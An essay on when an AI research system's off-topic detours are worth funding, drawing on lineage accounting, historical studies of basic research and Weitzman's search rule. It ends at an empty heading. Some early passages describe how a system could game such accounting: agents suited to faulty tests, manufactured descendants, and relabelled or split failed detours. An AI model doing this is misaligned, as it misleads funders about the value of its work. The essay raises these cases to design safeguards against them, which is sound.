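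Faulty tests do more damage when a search judges agents by their descendants. An agent that happens to suit the faulty tests raises the estimates for all its ancestors, and the system then produces more agents from the same family. Still, an agent that the Huxley-Gödel Machine developed on SWE-bench Verified solved 40.1 per cent of the tasks in a related benchmark that were not in the original set, compared with 34.8 per cent for the initial agent. The gain is therefore unlikely to have come entirely from fitting particular tests, but this doesn't show that the tests measure what people want.

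### Work too recent to have descendants

One objection to lineage accounting is that new work has had no time to lead to anything, which can distort the comparison between detours and other projects. Suppose all 700 on-topic projects in the example are more than a year old, but the system has drifted lately, so that 120 of the 300 off-topic projects began in the past few months and have led to nothing yet. Of the 180 older off-topic projects, 9 led to a valued result. That is 5 per cent, the same rate as for the on-topic projects.

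The remedy is to compare projects at the same age. With a horizon of one year, the observer leaves out every project that began less than a year ago and ignores any payoff that came after a project's first year. But the resulting figure always describes the system as it was at least a year earlier, and its developers may have replaced the underlying model since then.

To judge the new detour, a funder has only the past success rate of similar detours and any early signs from the work. The Huxley-Gödel Machine has the same difficulty. A newly created agent has no descendants, so its clade contains only itself, and the system must use the agent's own score, which predicts poorly. Thompson sampling helps by giving untested agents some chance of being selected, but the system can learn about a family only by spending compute on its first few members.

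### Manufactured descent

Another objection is that a system can manufacture descendants. After its first paper on caching, it could write fifty more that build on the first. Under lineage accounting, these papers get no credit unless one of them leads to a result that people value, and each one that doesn't adds to the number of detours begun. The Huxley-Gödel Machine has similar protection, because descendants that fail their tests lower an ancestor's estimate.

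It is harder to guard against a system that lists the caching study as a parent of everything it does. Any valued result would then descend from the study. The system need not be trying to cheat, since loading all its old notes at the start of every project would leave the same record. A log of the files it opened doesn't help, because it really did open them. A better test is to rerun the project without the caching notes, since the study was incidental if the result arrives just as soon.

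Reruns are expensive, but only the ancestors of valued results need them, which in the example means nine off-topic projects rather than 300. One rerun per project is not enough, because an AI system may produce different work each time. Ten runs with each detour and ten without would total 180 runs, and a funder who can't afford that could test a random sample of the nine projects.

Counting projects also leaves room for manipulation. If the system splits one of its nine successful detours into ten small ones, the share of detours that led to a valued result rises from 3 per cent to almost 6 (18 of 309). Weighting each project by the compute it used removes most of this effect. Someone other than the system also has to label the off-topic projects before their outcomes are known. Otherwise the system could improve its record by relabelling unsuccessful detours as on-topic work.

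Lineage accounting can also miss real benefits. A person may read the caching paper and use the idea in another field without telling anyone. A negative result may save others months of work and leave no descendant. This probably affects detours more than on-topic work, since their uses are more likely to lie elsewhere, as they did for most of the sleeping beauties. A low conversion rate is therefore open to challenge. But a defender who attributes a low rate to unrecorded influence should be able to point to some examples, because a claim of unrecorded benefits is as hard to refute as a claim of future ones.

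## What did tracing inventions back to basic research find?

In the 1960s, two American government bodies paid for large studies that traced inventions back to the research behind them. They wanted to know how much technology owes to basic research, which aims at understanding rather than at a particular use. Investigators for the Department of Defense's Project Hindsight credited almost nothing to research without a practical aim, while those for the National Science Foundation's TRACES credited most of the key events to it. Such research is the nearest thing to a detour in these studies, though the two differ because work done out of curiosity can look useful from the start.

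### Project Hindsight

The Department of Defense began Project Hindsight in 1965, partly to learn how to manage research so that someone would use the results. Sherwin and Isenson's *Project Hindsight* (1967) summarised the findings in *Science*. The fullest account is *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), by the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering.

Teams of the department's own scientists and engineers examined 20 pieces of military equipment, including Polaris and Minuteman missiles, torpedoes, sea mines, a howitzer, a transport aircraft and a navigation satellite. In each, they looked for technology that an earlier system for the same job had not used. They then traced that technology back, through documents and interviews, to "events", short periods of work in which someone had a new idea and first showed that it was feasible. In one event, in October 1957, researchers at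 Johns Hopkins University began to work out how to find a satellite's whole orbit from the changing frequency of its radio signal during a single pass.

The teams documented 710 events and classed 91 per cent as technology and 9 per cent as science. Only 0.3 per cent, or about two events, came from undirected research, which scientists do to extend knowledge rather than to solve an assigned problem.

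The method gave fairly consistent results. Two teams separately studied the Mark 46 torpedo, and one investigated almost 40 per cent more events than the other. The longer list contained about 90 per cent of the events on the shorter one, and the two lists agreed closely on details such as who had paid for the research and how much it had cost.

The teams concentrated on work since the Second World War, which left out most of the time in which undirected research could have proved useful. By the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's own figures, directed basic research took a median of nine years to reach a weapon, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. Engineers began to develop the Bullpup missile in 1954, so any research that took 20 years to reach it would have been too early for the teams to count.

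The comparison with an earlier system excluded even more. The earlier systems had been in use 10 to 20 years before, and anything the old and new systems had in common was not counted. Sherwin and Isenson report that only 10 per cent of the innovations already existed when engineers designed the earlier system. All the weapons depended on Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations, but these were not counted because the older weapons depended on them too.

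The count also gave every event equal weight, though few people would give the transistor the same weight as an improved torpedo propeller. The transistor, together with other solid-state devices, was one of only two cases the teams found in which recent science had given engineers a fundamentally different way of doing something. The other was the thermal battery. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering conceded that basic research was comparatively valuable wherever it paid off, and that undirected research had been immensely valuable over 50 years or more.

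### TRACES

The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, sponsored the second study, the IIT Research Institute's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). The researchers chose five innovations: the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (compounds used in computer memory) and matrix isolation (trapping reactive molecules in a frozen gas to study them).

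For each of the five innovations, the IIT Research Institute charted the major research events that led to it, going back as far as the 1850s. The chart for ferrites, for instance, starts with crystal chemistry. The institute sorted the events into non-mission research, mission-oriented research, and development and application. About 70 per cent were non-mission research, and these events were most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation. The institute concluded that all five innovations originated in non-mission research.

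### How much the time window explains

The dates on the TRACES charts allow a rough test of how much of the disagreement comes from looking back over different periods. Twenty years before an innovation, about 70 per cent of its non-mission events had already happened, compared with 38 per cent of its mission-oriented ones. Ten years before, the figures were 85 and 62 per cent.

Suppose TRACES had covered 100 events, 70 of them non-mission, and the researchers had looked back only 20 years. They would have found 21 of the 70 non-mission events and at least 62 per cent of the other 30, perhaps all of them, since development usually comes late. Non-mission events would then have made up between 41 and 53 per cent of the events found. The same calculation for ten years gives the third row of the table.

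| Study and events counted | Share |
|---|---|
| TRACES, non-mission, full period | about 70% |
| TRACES, non-mission, last 20 years only | 41–53% |
| TRACES, non-mission, last 10 years only | 26–48% |
| Hindsight, all science | 9% |
| Hindsight, undirected science | 0.3% |

The shorter window therefore explains a good part of the gap, but applying it to TRACES would still have left a figure well above 0.3 per cent. Differing definitions explain some of the rest, because "non-mission" may cover more than "undirected". Counting all of Hindsight's science as non-mission would raise its share to 9 per cent, but that is generous, since nearly 95 per cent of all its events were responses to a recognised defence need.

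The remaining difference, between 9 per cent and at least 26 per cent, must come from the choice of cases, Hindsight's comparison with earlier systems, and the investigators' judgement about which events mattered. Someone would have to apply both methods to the same inventions to separate these causes.

The cases were very different. A new torpedo usually does an old torpedo's job better, and Sherwin and Isenson attribute such gains to the combined effect of many innovations. The TRACES cases tend to be things that had no close predecessor. Two of the five, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, are tools for doing science, so science unsurprisingly figures largely in their history. Each sponsor also chose cases close to its own work and got an answer that suited it. Neither set of cases represents technology in general, though this doesn't make either count dishonest.

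Hindsight did not settle the question even within the Department of Defense. In the same period, a task force on basic research from the Defense Science Board, which advises the department, recommended raising the basic research budget by 8 to 10 per cent a year for five years. It also held that relevance to the department's needs "must be broadly interpreted". Later researchers returned to Hindsight's approach in a series of studies between 2004 and 2006. *Enhancing Army Science and Technology* (Chait, Lyons and colleagues, 2007) draws on those studies' findings about a tank, a helicopter and two missiles, all of which had reached full production.

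### Rejected ideas and a cancelled missile

Hindsight's most useful evidence about tolerance comes from cases where a researcher was working on a recognised military problem, but other experts thought the approach was poor and favoured a more popular one. The researcher left the group, found new funding and carried on. According to the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, at least four of these approaches eventually became the dominant technology, and a strict test of cost-effectiveness would probably have stopped them.

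These cases are more like detours than most undirected research is, because competent people looked at the work and judged it unpromising. They support the third premise of the stepping-stone defence, that nobody can reliably identify the stepping stones in advance. But the teams worked backwards from successful weapons, so they could not count the researchers who left in the same way and achieved nothing.

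The Office recommended several sources of funding for every field, so that a researcher turned down by one funder could try another. It did not conclude that a funder should tolerate everything. Each funder can still refuse, and an unpopular idea survives only if at least one agrees to support it. An AI research system that depends on one developer for its computing time has no other source if that developer refuses.

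Hindsight had no control group of failures because, according to the Office, failure is hard to define. Its example is Navaho, a long-range missile that never entered service. The Air Force had given researchers specific but generous technical objectives and left them free to try several approaches. Hindsight's teams found that the project had been one of the most prolific sources of technology for other weapons. Counting Navaho as a failure in 1960 would have missed most of its value, but that value was not a reason to keep building the missile, since other projects could use the technology without it.

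### Medicine

The best-known study of this kind in medicine is by Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps, published in *Science* in 1976. They took ten major clinical advances in heart and lung medicine and identified the earlier papers they judged essential to them. They reported that 41 per cent of these papers were not clinically oriented at the time, and that 62 per cent came from basic research.

The 41 per cent is the figure that matters for detours, although people often quote the 62 per cent. The two figures also show that basic research need not look irrelevant. If 62 per cent of the papers were basic research and only 41 per cent lacked a clinical aim, at least 21 per cent were basic research with a clinical aim.

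Funders frequently cited the study, and many people took it as a reason to pay for laboratory science, according to Times Higher Education's *Key basic research study proves fatally ambiguous* (2003). But Smith's *Comroe and Dripps revisited* (1987) argued that the study was itself unscientific and called for bigger and better ones.

Grant, Green and Mason (2003) took up that challenge in *Basic research and health*, first trying to repeat the original method on neonatal intensive care, the treatment of seriously ill newborn babies. In a longer report of the work, *From bedside to bench* (2010), they concluded that the method, as Comroe and Dripps described it, was not repeatable, reliable or valid.

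Grant and colleagues then took a different approach. They used a Delphi survey, in which experts answer questions over several rounds, to identify five of the most important advances in the field. They traced the research behind each advance through publication databases instead of asking judges which earlier papers had been essential. After a lag of about 17 years, between 2 and 21 per cent of that research counted as basic, depending on the advance.

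This range can be compared with Comroe and Dripps's 62 per cent, but not directly with their 41 per cent, because research that isn't basic may also lack a clinical aim. It doesn't refute the 62 per cent, since Grant and colleagues studied a different branch of medicine and used a different method, which they warn has significant limitations. Their stronger result is that they couldn't repeat Comroe and Dripps's study, because the paper didn't explain exactly how to choose the key articles. Hindsight's two torpedo teams, by contrast, were able to follow the same instructions and largely agreed.

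The dispute has continued, partly because campaigners on animal research have used the study. In 2010 the advocacy group Speaking of Research published *In defense of “The scientific basis for the support of biomedical science”*, which defended the study against a critic.

Even an undisputed figure for basic research's share of key papers would be hard to interpret without knowing its share of funding. Grant and colleagues report that basic research rose from 42 per cent of British public spending on civil research in 1991/92 to 61 per cent in 1998/99. If basic research also received about 61 per cent of the funding for the papers Comroe and Dripps studied, then a 62 per cent share of the key papers would mean that it produced about as many of them per pound as other research did.

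### Following citations forward

Citation databases let researchers start from the research instead of the invention. In *The Dual Frontier*, Ahmadpoor and Jones (2017) linked 32 million research articles to 4.8 million American patents and measured the distance from each article to the nearest patent. An article that a patent cites directly has a distance of 1, an article cited by one of those has a distance of 2, and so on.

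They found that 80 per cent of articles with at least one citation lead to a patent through such a chain, and 61 per cent of patents lead back to an article. Most of the linked articles were two to four steps from a patent, and most of the linked patents were the same distance from an article.

Ahmadpoor and Jones started with research articles, so they could count the ones that no patent ever linked back to. Hindsight, TRACES, and Comroe and Dripps could not do this because they started with successes. The finding that 80 per cent of articles link to a patent still leaves out articles that nobody cited, which are the most likely to have led nowhere.

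It is also much too high to serve as a rate of useful results, because long chains of citations make a link to some patent almost inevitable. Suppose that patents cite only 1 per cent of articles, chosen at random, and that every article is cited by ten other articles. Within two steps, 110 articles cite the original directly or indirectly, if none overlap, and there is a 67 per cent chance that a patent cites at least one of them. Within three steps there are 1,110 such articles, and the chance exceeds 99.99 per cent, whatever the original article's subject.

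A citation also doesn't show that the later work depended on the earlier work. Authors cite papers for background, and patent examiners add citations to work that the inventor may never have read. Many patents are worthless, too. The forward count therefore includes the missing failures, but it doesn't show whether the research was necessary or the patent valuable.

### From human science to AI systems

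All these studies give funders some reason to support research without an obvious use. Even Hindsight's investigators, who could have dismissed such research, described its long-term value as immense. But none of the studies compared funders who tolerated more apparent irrelevance with those who tolerated less, so they can't show how much tolerance is best. They are even weaker evidence for supporting any particular project that seems irrelevant, because they describe large bodies of research from which other scientists later took what they needed.

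These studies also don't show how often an AI system's seemingly irrelevant work proves useful, which is what a funder needs to know. Most of them left out the failures, and the older ones sorted research by its purpose, such as whether a scientist was working on an assigned problem. An AI system that chooses its own questions has no assigned problem, so all its work would count as undirected, whether it concerned malaria or its own cache. These categories therefore wouldn't separate the work that looked irrelevant from the rest.

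The conversion rate also depends on how much poor work people have already screened out. A human scientist usually has to complete years of training and persuade a funder before starting a project. An AI system can start thousands of projects with no comparable check. If most of the extra projects are worthless, the rate falls even though the number of stepping stones stays the same.

Finally, undirected research was useful partly in ways that an AI system's work may not be. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering found that undirected research contributed most to the weapons indirectly, by training the scientists and engineers who later did the directed work and by producing instruments that they used. A student who spends three years on an obscure problem in physics may learn skills that are useful for decades, but when an AI system finishes a study of caching, the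 underlying model is usually unchanged. Developers could use the records of the study to train a later model, but they could then test whether that model does better research than one trained without those records.

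## When is a detour worth its cost?

Almost any detour could prove to be a stepping stone, so a funder needs to ask whether a particular detour has a higher expected value than the best other use of the money. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce treated research this way as early as 1879, in his "Note on the Theory of the Economy of Research", published in a report of the US Coast Survey. Wible (1994), in *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*, reads the note as an economic model of how to select research projects and suggests it may be the first modern scientific work in economics.

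### Peirce's economy of research

Peirce asked how researchers with a fixed amount of money, time and energy could add most to the value of what they know. He compared studies by their economic urgency:

urgency = value of the next small gain in precision / cost of that gain

Researchers should begin with the most urgent study. As they continue, each further gain usually takes more resources and matters less, so the study becomes less urgent. When it is only as urgent as a second study, they should carry on both at rates that keep them equally urgent, and later add a third. Peirce used this method to work out how long to swing a pendulum with its heavy end up and how long with it down.

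In *§23. Economy of Research*, a later passage, Peirce adds that knowledge which leads to other knowledge is worth more in proportion to the trouble it saves. By this measure, if a caching study saves computing time on later experiments, that saving is worth the same however irrelevant the study looked. A stepping stone that brings a result forward by only a week is worth very little.

Peirce's theory also gives a rule for leaving a study, which is to stop when the next unit of effort would achieve more elsewhere. But the rule works best when returns fall smoothly, and a detour may yield nothing for months and then a great deal at once. Peirce later conceded that the curve of usefulness is "saw shaped". Now and then a small addition to knowledge is of great use, as when Lord Rayleigh's more exact measurement of nitrogen's density led to the discovery of argon. A funder considering a long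 shot needs a method that can handle such uneven returns.

### Weitzman's rule

The economist Martin Weitzman provided one a century after Peirce's note, in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979). In it, Pandora has a row of closed boxes. She knows what each box costs to open and the odds of each possible prize in it. She can open as many as she likes, one at a time, but keeps only the best prize. She has to decide which box to open first and when to stop.

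Weitzman gives each box a reservation value, which is the prize Pandora would need to have in hand already to be indifferent between opening the box and stopping. If she doesn't mind waiting, the reservation value z of a box with cost c and unknown prize X solves

c = E[max(X − z, 0)]

The right-hand side is the average improvement on z that the box would bring. Weitzman proves that Pandora does best if she always opens the closed box with the highest z, and stops once her best prize exceeds the z of every box still closed. She can work out each box's z without considering the other boxes.

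The formula becomes simple for a research project that yields V with probability p and otherwise nothing. A funder with z in hand gains V − z if the project succeeds, so the expected improvement is p(V − z). Setting this equal to c gives

z = V − c/p

Suppose a funder wants to make an AI system's experiments cheaper and could try either a detour through the caching study or a direct project.

| | Detour | Direct project |
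|---|---|---|
| Value if it succeeds, V | 100 | 50 |
| Chance of success, p | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Cost, c | 2 | 2 |
| Expected profit on its own, pV − c | 3 | 23 |
| Reservation value, V − c/p | 60 | 46 |

By Weitzman's rule the detour goes first, although its expected profit is 3 and the direct project's is 23. Working out both orders in full confirms this:

Detour first: −2 + 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × (−2 + 0.5 × 50) = 24.85

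Direct first: −2 + 0.5 × (−2 + 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 50) + 0.5 × (−2 + 0.05 × 100) = 24.75

A funder who starts with the direct project will want to try the detour afterwards whatever happens, because even a success brings only 50, less than 60. A funder who starts with the detour can skip the direct project if the detour succeeds. The final prize is the same in both orders, so the difference of 0.1 comes entirely from saving a cost of 2 in 5 per cent of cases. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a survey, explains a similar pair of boxes in much the same way.

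Weitzman's own example is a research department that wants a cheaper way to make some product. One technology costs less to develop, takes less time and has a much higher expected reward, but the department should still start with the other, riskier one, which raises the expected value from 55.9 to 56.3. He concludes that "low-probability high-payoff situations should be prime candidates for early investigation". This is probably the best support that economics offers for detours, though starting with the riskier project gains very little in both examples. Having the detour available at all matters more. In the first example, it adds 1.85 to the 23 that the funder would expect from the direct project alone.

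### The point at which a detour drops out

The rule stops recommending the detour if its chance of success is too low.

| Chance of success | Reservation value | What the funder should do |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | Try the detour first |
| 3% | 33 | Try it only if the direct project fails |
| 1% | −100 | Never try it |

The detour falls to second place when p is below about 0.037, because 100 − 2/p is then less than 46. It drops out when p is below 0.02, because the expected payoff is then less than the cost. With p at 0.05, the detour falls to second place if it costs more than 2.7 or would be worth less than 86, and drops out if it costs more than 5 or would be worth less than 40.

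The bare stepping-stone defence has no such thresholds. With them, a defender who wants the detour to go first has to claim that p is at least 0.037, and a record of similar detours can provide evidence against that claim. In the invented record of 1,000 projects, 3 per cent of the off-topic ones led to a valued result, or between 1 and 2 per cent after the test of necessity. At 3 per cent, the funder should run the caching study only after the direct project has failed, and at 1.5 per cent it shouldn't run the study at all.

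A detour can also stop being worth its cost after it has begun, because each month without a payoff makes one less likely. The funder should then weigh that lower probability against the cost of the remaining work and ignore what they have already spent.

### What the rule assumes

Pandora keeps only her best prize. This suits a department that needs one production process, but not a funder who is choosing between a caching study and a malaria vaccine and would happily have both. If the prizes add up and there is money for both projects, each is worth running whenever its expected profit is positive. If there is money for only one, the funder should compare the profits directly, and the detour wins only if

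100p − 2 > 23

which requires p to be above 0.25. A detour with a 5 per cent chance is nowhere near this. The higher threshold is probably the more realistic one for AI research systems, which can propose far more questions than anyone can afford to pursue. Weitzman warns that his rule doesn't settle which boxes to choose when Pandora can open only some of them. It gives the right order only once she has chosen.

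Weitzman lists many other simplifications. Pandora runs one project at a time, is indifferent to risk and never comes across new boxes. She also has to open a box before taking what is in it. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, drops this last requirement, which allows for cases such as a funder adopting a method without testing it. Doval finds that both the order in which boxes are opened and the stopping rule can then change. Weitzman thought that something like his rule would survive in more realistic models, but he had no proof.

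Weitzman also assumes that the prizes are independent, which poorly fits an AI system that keeps returning to the same topic. If twenty caching studies have failed, the twenty-first has worse prospects than the first did. *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations* (2023) analyses a version in which the searcher recalculates the reservation values after each box. Dependence can also favour a detour. Weitzman expects that, other things being equal, a box is worth opening earlier if its contents reveal something about many others. A study that needs few resources and tests an assumption behind fifty other projects could therefore be worth running even if its own prize is small.

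*Schedules and Prioritization* (2026) points out that opening a box resolves all the uncertainty about it in one step. For a project whose value becomes clear gradually, the Gittins index gives a new reservation value at each stage and accounts for the option to quit. Suppose the detour has a 3 per cent chance of success, and a pilot study costing 0.5 has a 15 per cent chance of looking promising. After a promising pilot, the remaining work costs 1.5 and has a 20 per cent chance of success. The expected cost is then 0.5 + 0.15 × 1.5 = 0.725 instead of 2, and the reservation value rises from 33 to 76. The detour now goes first, but only if the funder stops when the pilot disappoints.

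### Detours that lead to other projects

A stepping stone may be valuable only for the work it makes possible. *Pandora's Box Problem with Order Constraints* (Boodaghians, Lazos and colleagues, 2020) studies boxes that Pandora can open only after certain others, and mentions research funding as an example. Weitzman's original rule fails here because Pandora may need to open an expensive box with little in it to reach better ones. The paper proves that a rule of the same form is still optimal if the boxes form a tree, in which each box has one predecessor. The threshold for a box then has to include the value of the boxes it leads to.

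Suppose the caching study costs 2 and produces nothing that people want, but allows one follow-up project with the same odds, cost and prize as the original detour. Together they cost 4 for a single 5 per cent chance of 100. The study's threshold is therefore 100 − 4/0.05 = 20, so the direct project should go first.

Now suppose that the study makes ten such follow-ups possible and that their chances are independent. A funder with z in hand can expect each follow-up they run to add 0.05(100 − z) − 2, or 3 − 0.05z. They will run about eight of them on average before one succeeds or the list ends. The study is just worth its cost of 2 when

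8 × (3 − 0.05z) = 2

which gives a z of about 55. This is above 46, so the study now goes before the direct project. The example bears out Stanley and Lehman's advice to look for ideas that open up new possibilities, and it shows roughly how much those possibilities are worth. It also shows what a defender has to establish. If the ten follow-ups all depend on the same doubtful idea and would succeed or fail together, nine of them add nothing and the threshold is 20 again.

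Real research is rarely a tree, because a later result usually draws on several earlier ones. Boodaghians and colleagues show that for more general networks, even finding a close approximation to the best plan is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method. The best order may also change as results come in. A funder can calculate thresholds for a simple family of projects, but should treat them only as rough guides for a whole field.

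### Choosing the numbers to suit

A critic can object that nobody knows p or V. Someone who wants the caching study to go first can put p at 5 per cent, and someone who wants to drop it can put p at 1 per cent. The choice matters more for long shots because the formula divides by p. If a project costs 2, halving p from 80 to 40 per cent lowers its reservation value by 2.5, but halving p from 4 to 2 per cent lowers it by 50.

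A funder has to spend the money on something, so refusing to guess doesn't avoid the problem. *On "The Economy of Research"* (2018), an article about Peirce, notes that scientists with limited resources have to estimate the expected benefits and costs of their research. They can also start with a poor estimate and improve it. *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) shows that simple reservation values remain optimal for a large class of ways a searcher might learn during the search.

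Past conversion rates limit which values of p a defender can plausibly claim. If the true chance of success were 3.7 per cent, 80 similar detours would all fail less than 5 per cent of the time. At 2 per cent, it would take 149 detours for the chance that all fail to drop below 5 per cent. So a funder who has seen 80 mature detours of one kind fail without a success has good reason to stop prioritising that kind, and after 149 to stop running it at all. Both figures assume that the detours were independent. If they were not, more failures would be needed.

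The defender may answer that the caching study is unlike the earlier detours. That could be true, but the difference has to be visible beforehand, as a successful pilot would be, so that the funder can check whether past detours with the same feature did better. If the defender treats every new detour as unique, no record could count against it, and the defender's promise is again unfalsifiable.

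The funder can also score forecasts. Before each detour, the system or its defender states a probability of success, and afterwards someone else records the outcome. The Brier score, a common measure, is the average squared difference between the forecasts and the outcomes, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Suppose a system gives 5 per cent to each of 200 detours. If its forecasts are accurate, about ten should succeed, and if the detours are also independent, the chance of two or fewer successes is about 1 in 430. If only two succeed, the funder can reasonably treat the system's next "5 per cent" as 1 per cent, which is too low to justify the caching study.

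A single outcome shows almost nothing about whether a 5 per cent forecast was accurate, so scoring works best with forecasters who make many forecasts. An AI system that starts thousands of projects can build up a long record of forecasts far faster than a human scientist. Estimates of V are harder to check. People can value the results that arrive, but 200 outcomes can't test the claim that a detour has a one-in-a-million chance of producing something worth three million.

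### Tiny probabilities of vast value

This also lets the defender rescue any detour by claiming a large enough V. For any p above zero, a large enough V makes V − c/p as high as the defender likes. At one chance in a million and a cost of 2, a prize of 2,000,100 gives a reservation value of 100 and puts the detour ahead of the direct project. The defender of the caching study only has to say that cheaper computing might one day help save a few million lives.

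Philosophers know this problem as Pascal's mugging. Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the name in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*, and Nick Bostrom turned the problem into a dialogue, *Pascal's mugging* (2009). A mugger without a weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back more than it contains. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the offer and finally claims magic powers. If Pascal goes by expected value and gives the mugger even a tiny chance of keeping any promise he makes, a large enough promise will make Pascal hand over his wallet.

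The difficulty remains even if we give up expected value. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for ten years with probability 0.999, then for 100 years with a probability 0.1 per cent lower again, and so on. Each swap looks sensible, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living at all. They prove that every theory of such choices is reckless, timid or non-transitive. Under a reckless theory, it is worth giving up any certain good for a tiny chance of something vast enough. Under a timid theory, some tiny extra risks are not worth taking, however large the possible gain. Under a non-transitive theory, each swap can be an improvement without the last ticket being better than the first.

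A funder who doesn't want to be reckless could put an upper limit M on value. No detour is worth running if p is below c/M. With c = 2 and M = 10,000, that rules out anything less likely than 1 in 5,000. Beckstead and Thomas object that a limit on value has strange consequences. If the world is already close to the limit, greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of poor people would add little value just because things had gone well in remote galaxies long ago. But the funder can set a limit without making a claim about value in general. For instance, more efficient caching can't save more computing time than people use. A defender who claims a larger benefit has to describe another way to achieve it, and p then has to include the chance that it works.

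Beckstead and Thomas show that risk aversion solves the problem only if it is so extreme that ever larger prizes add almost no value, so it isn't an easier answer.

A rule of ignoring outcomes below some small probability works badly for detours, because nobody knows which result a detour will lead to. If a detour has one chance in 100,000 of producing each of 1,000 different useful results, the chance of at least one is about 1 per cent, but a funder who looked at the results one at a time would ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by looking at the probability of a result at least as good as a given one. Even so, a funder who turns down 10,000 detours, each with one chance in 1,000 of producing a stepping stone, can expect to lose about ten stepping stones. Any cut-off therefore has to apply to everything the funder supports, taken together, rather than to each detour.

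In an unpublished draft, *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek proposes ignoring outlandish outcomes instead of improbable ones. He compares the mugger with a warlord who will release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in a week. Both chances are tiny, but snow fits our best understanding of the world and the mugger's interdimensional magic doesn't. Kaczmarek thinks people may ignore the mugger but must take the warlord's offer seriously. By this standard, a small chance that the caching study will halve the cost of experiments deserves some weight, but a chance that it will overturn the laws of physics needn't get any.

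The distinction is useful, but it doesn't stop every mugging. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action will change it. A defender of detours can do the same, since it is physically possible for a paper on caching to have some slight effect on the next million years.

Another reply is that larger promises deserve less belief. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue Bostrom's dialogue, and their Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will deliver x days of bliss at

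1 / (10⁶ × (x + 1,000))

The expected number of days then stays below one millionth, however large x is. The mugger responds with a more elaborate offer, which forces Pascal to choose a steeper formula, and then accuses him of making up formulas to justify keeping his wallet. A research funder has a better answer to that charge, because past results show how quickly successes become rarer as their value rises. If results worth ten times as much have been twenty times as rare, each tenfold increase in V halves pV. Nobody can confirm that the pattern continues beyond the largest result on record, but a defender who says that it stops just at the potential value of the caching study should have a reason.

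### Rival claims to the same prize

Hiller and Hasan's own solution is that there are many possible muggers. If Pascal keeps his wallet, he may meet someone else tomorrow who can give him just as much for it. Thinking about this mugger's offer doesn't make it more likely than the offers he hasn't thought of, so he may discount it as long as enough similar rewards are available if he refuses.

Detours have rivals of this kind too, since work on licence plates might save humanity just as conceivably as work on caching. When two projects compete for the same payoff V, the difference between their reservation values in Weitzman's formula depends only on c/p, the ratio of cost to probability of success. The project with the better chance per unit of cost therefore goes first, whatever the size of V.

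Yudkowsky anticipated a difficulty with replies like this, which is that even a small difference between the chances of the rival scenarios dominates the decision. If V is 10¹² and caching has an advantage over licence plates of one in a billion, that advantage is worth 1,000, far more than either project costs. But the defender then has to show that the advantage exists, and no conversion rate or scored forecast is precise enough to detect it. Direct work could also lead to the discovery that the defender hopes to get from caching, since a malaria vaccine would save children, one of whom might grow up to make it.

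## Can a whole agenda fail when each of its detours is excusable?

Suppose an AI research system has finished 100 detours, on topics such as caching and licence plates, and none has led to anything people want. A defender can fairly excuse any one of them by pointing out that most detours fail. But if the defender also claims that one detour in twenty succeeds, this can't excuse all 100 failures, because about five of the detours should have succeeded.

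### Testing a claimed conversion rate

Let r be the conversion rate that the defender claims, meaning the share of all detours begun that become stepping stones within the horizon. If n detours have passed their horizon and their outcomes are independent, the chance that none has paid off is

(1 − r)ⁿ

If r is 5 per cent, any one detour has a 95 per cent chance of being barren, so a single barren detour is hardly evidence of anything. The chance of 59 barren detours in a row is only 4.8 per cent. Statisticians conventionally reject a claim if a result this bad would have less than a 5 per cent chance were the claim true. A funder can therefore reject the claim that r is 5 per cent after 59 barren detours, even though none of them counted for much by itself.

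| Claimed rate | Barren detours needed to reject it | Detours per expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 20 |
| 1% | 299 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,000 |

The defender can delay refutation by claiming a lower success rate, but the funder then expects to pay for more detours per useful result. A defender who won't name any rate is back to the unfalsifiable claim that a detour "may" prove useful.

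Doctors use the same arithmetic to estimate the risk of complications they have not yet seen. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, remind surgeons that if nothing has gone wrong in n operations, the risk could still be as high as about 3/n. Similarly, 59 unproductive detours show that an agenda's conversion rate is probably not above 5 per cent, but not that it is zero.

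The verdict can also be wrong. About one in twenty agendas with a true rate of 5 per cent will produce nothing in their first 59 detours. The risk is much greater if the funder monitors the record continuously and stops the agenda at the first run of 59 failures, because an agenda with that rate will have such a run after about 390 detours on average. The funder can avoid this by deciding beforehand which detours to count, or by waiting for a longer run, such as 180 failures, which would occur only about once in 200,000 detours.

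The funder can still reject the claim after a detour has succeeded. The funder can reject a success rate of 5 per cent after 93 detours if exactly one has succeeded, and after 124 if exactly two have.

A human laboratory that starts four detours a year needs almost 15 years to start 59 and about 750 years to start 2,995. Even after 15 years, its staff and methods have probably changed, so the early failures are weak evidence about the present agenda. An AI system that starts 100 a week needs less than a week for 59 and about 30 weeks for 2,995. Running detours in parallel doesn't shorten the horizon, so the funder still has to wait one full horizon after the last detour starts.

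A large number of agents can still produce few detours. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes a population of some ten thousand AI researchers that compete for computing time by writing proposals. Each funded project employs roughly a hundred of them. The population had filed about 150 proposals, and a few tens became projects. Even if every project had been a detour, there would barely be enough to test a claim of 5 per cent.

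### Detours that fail together

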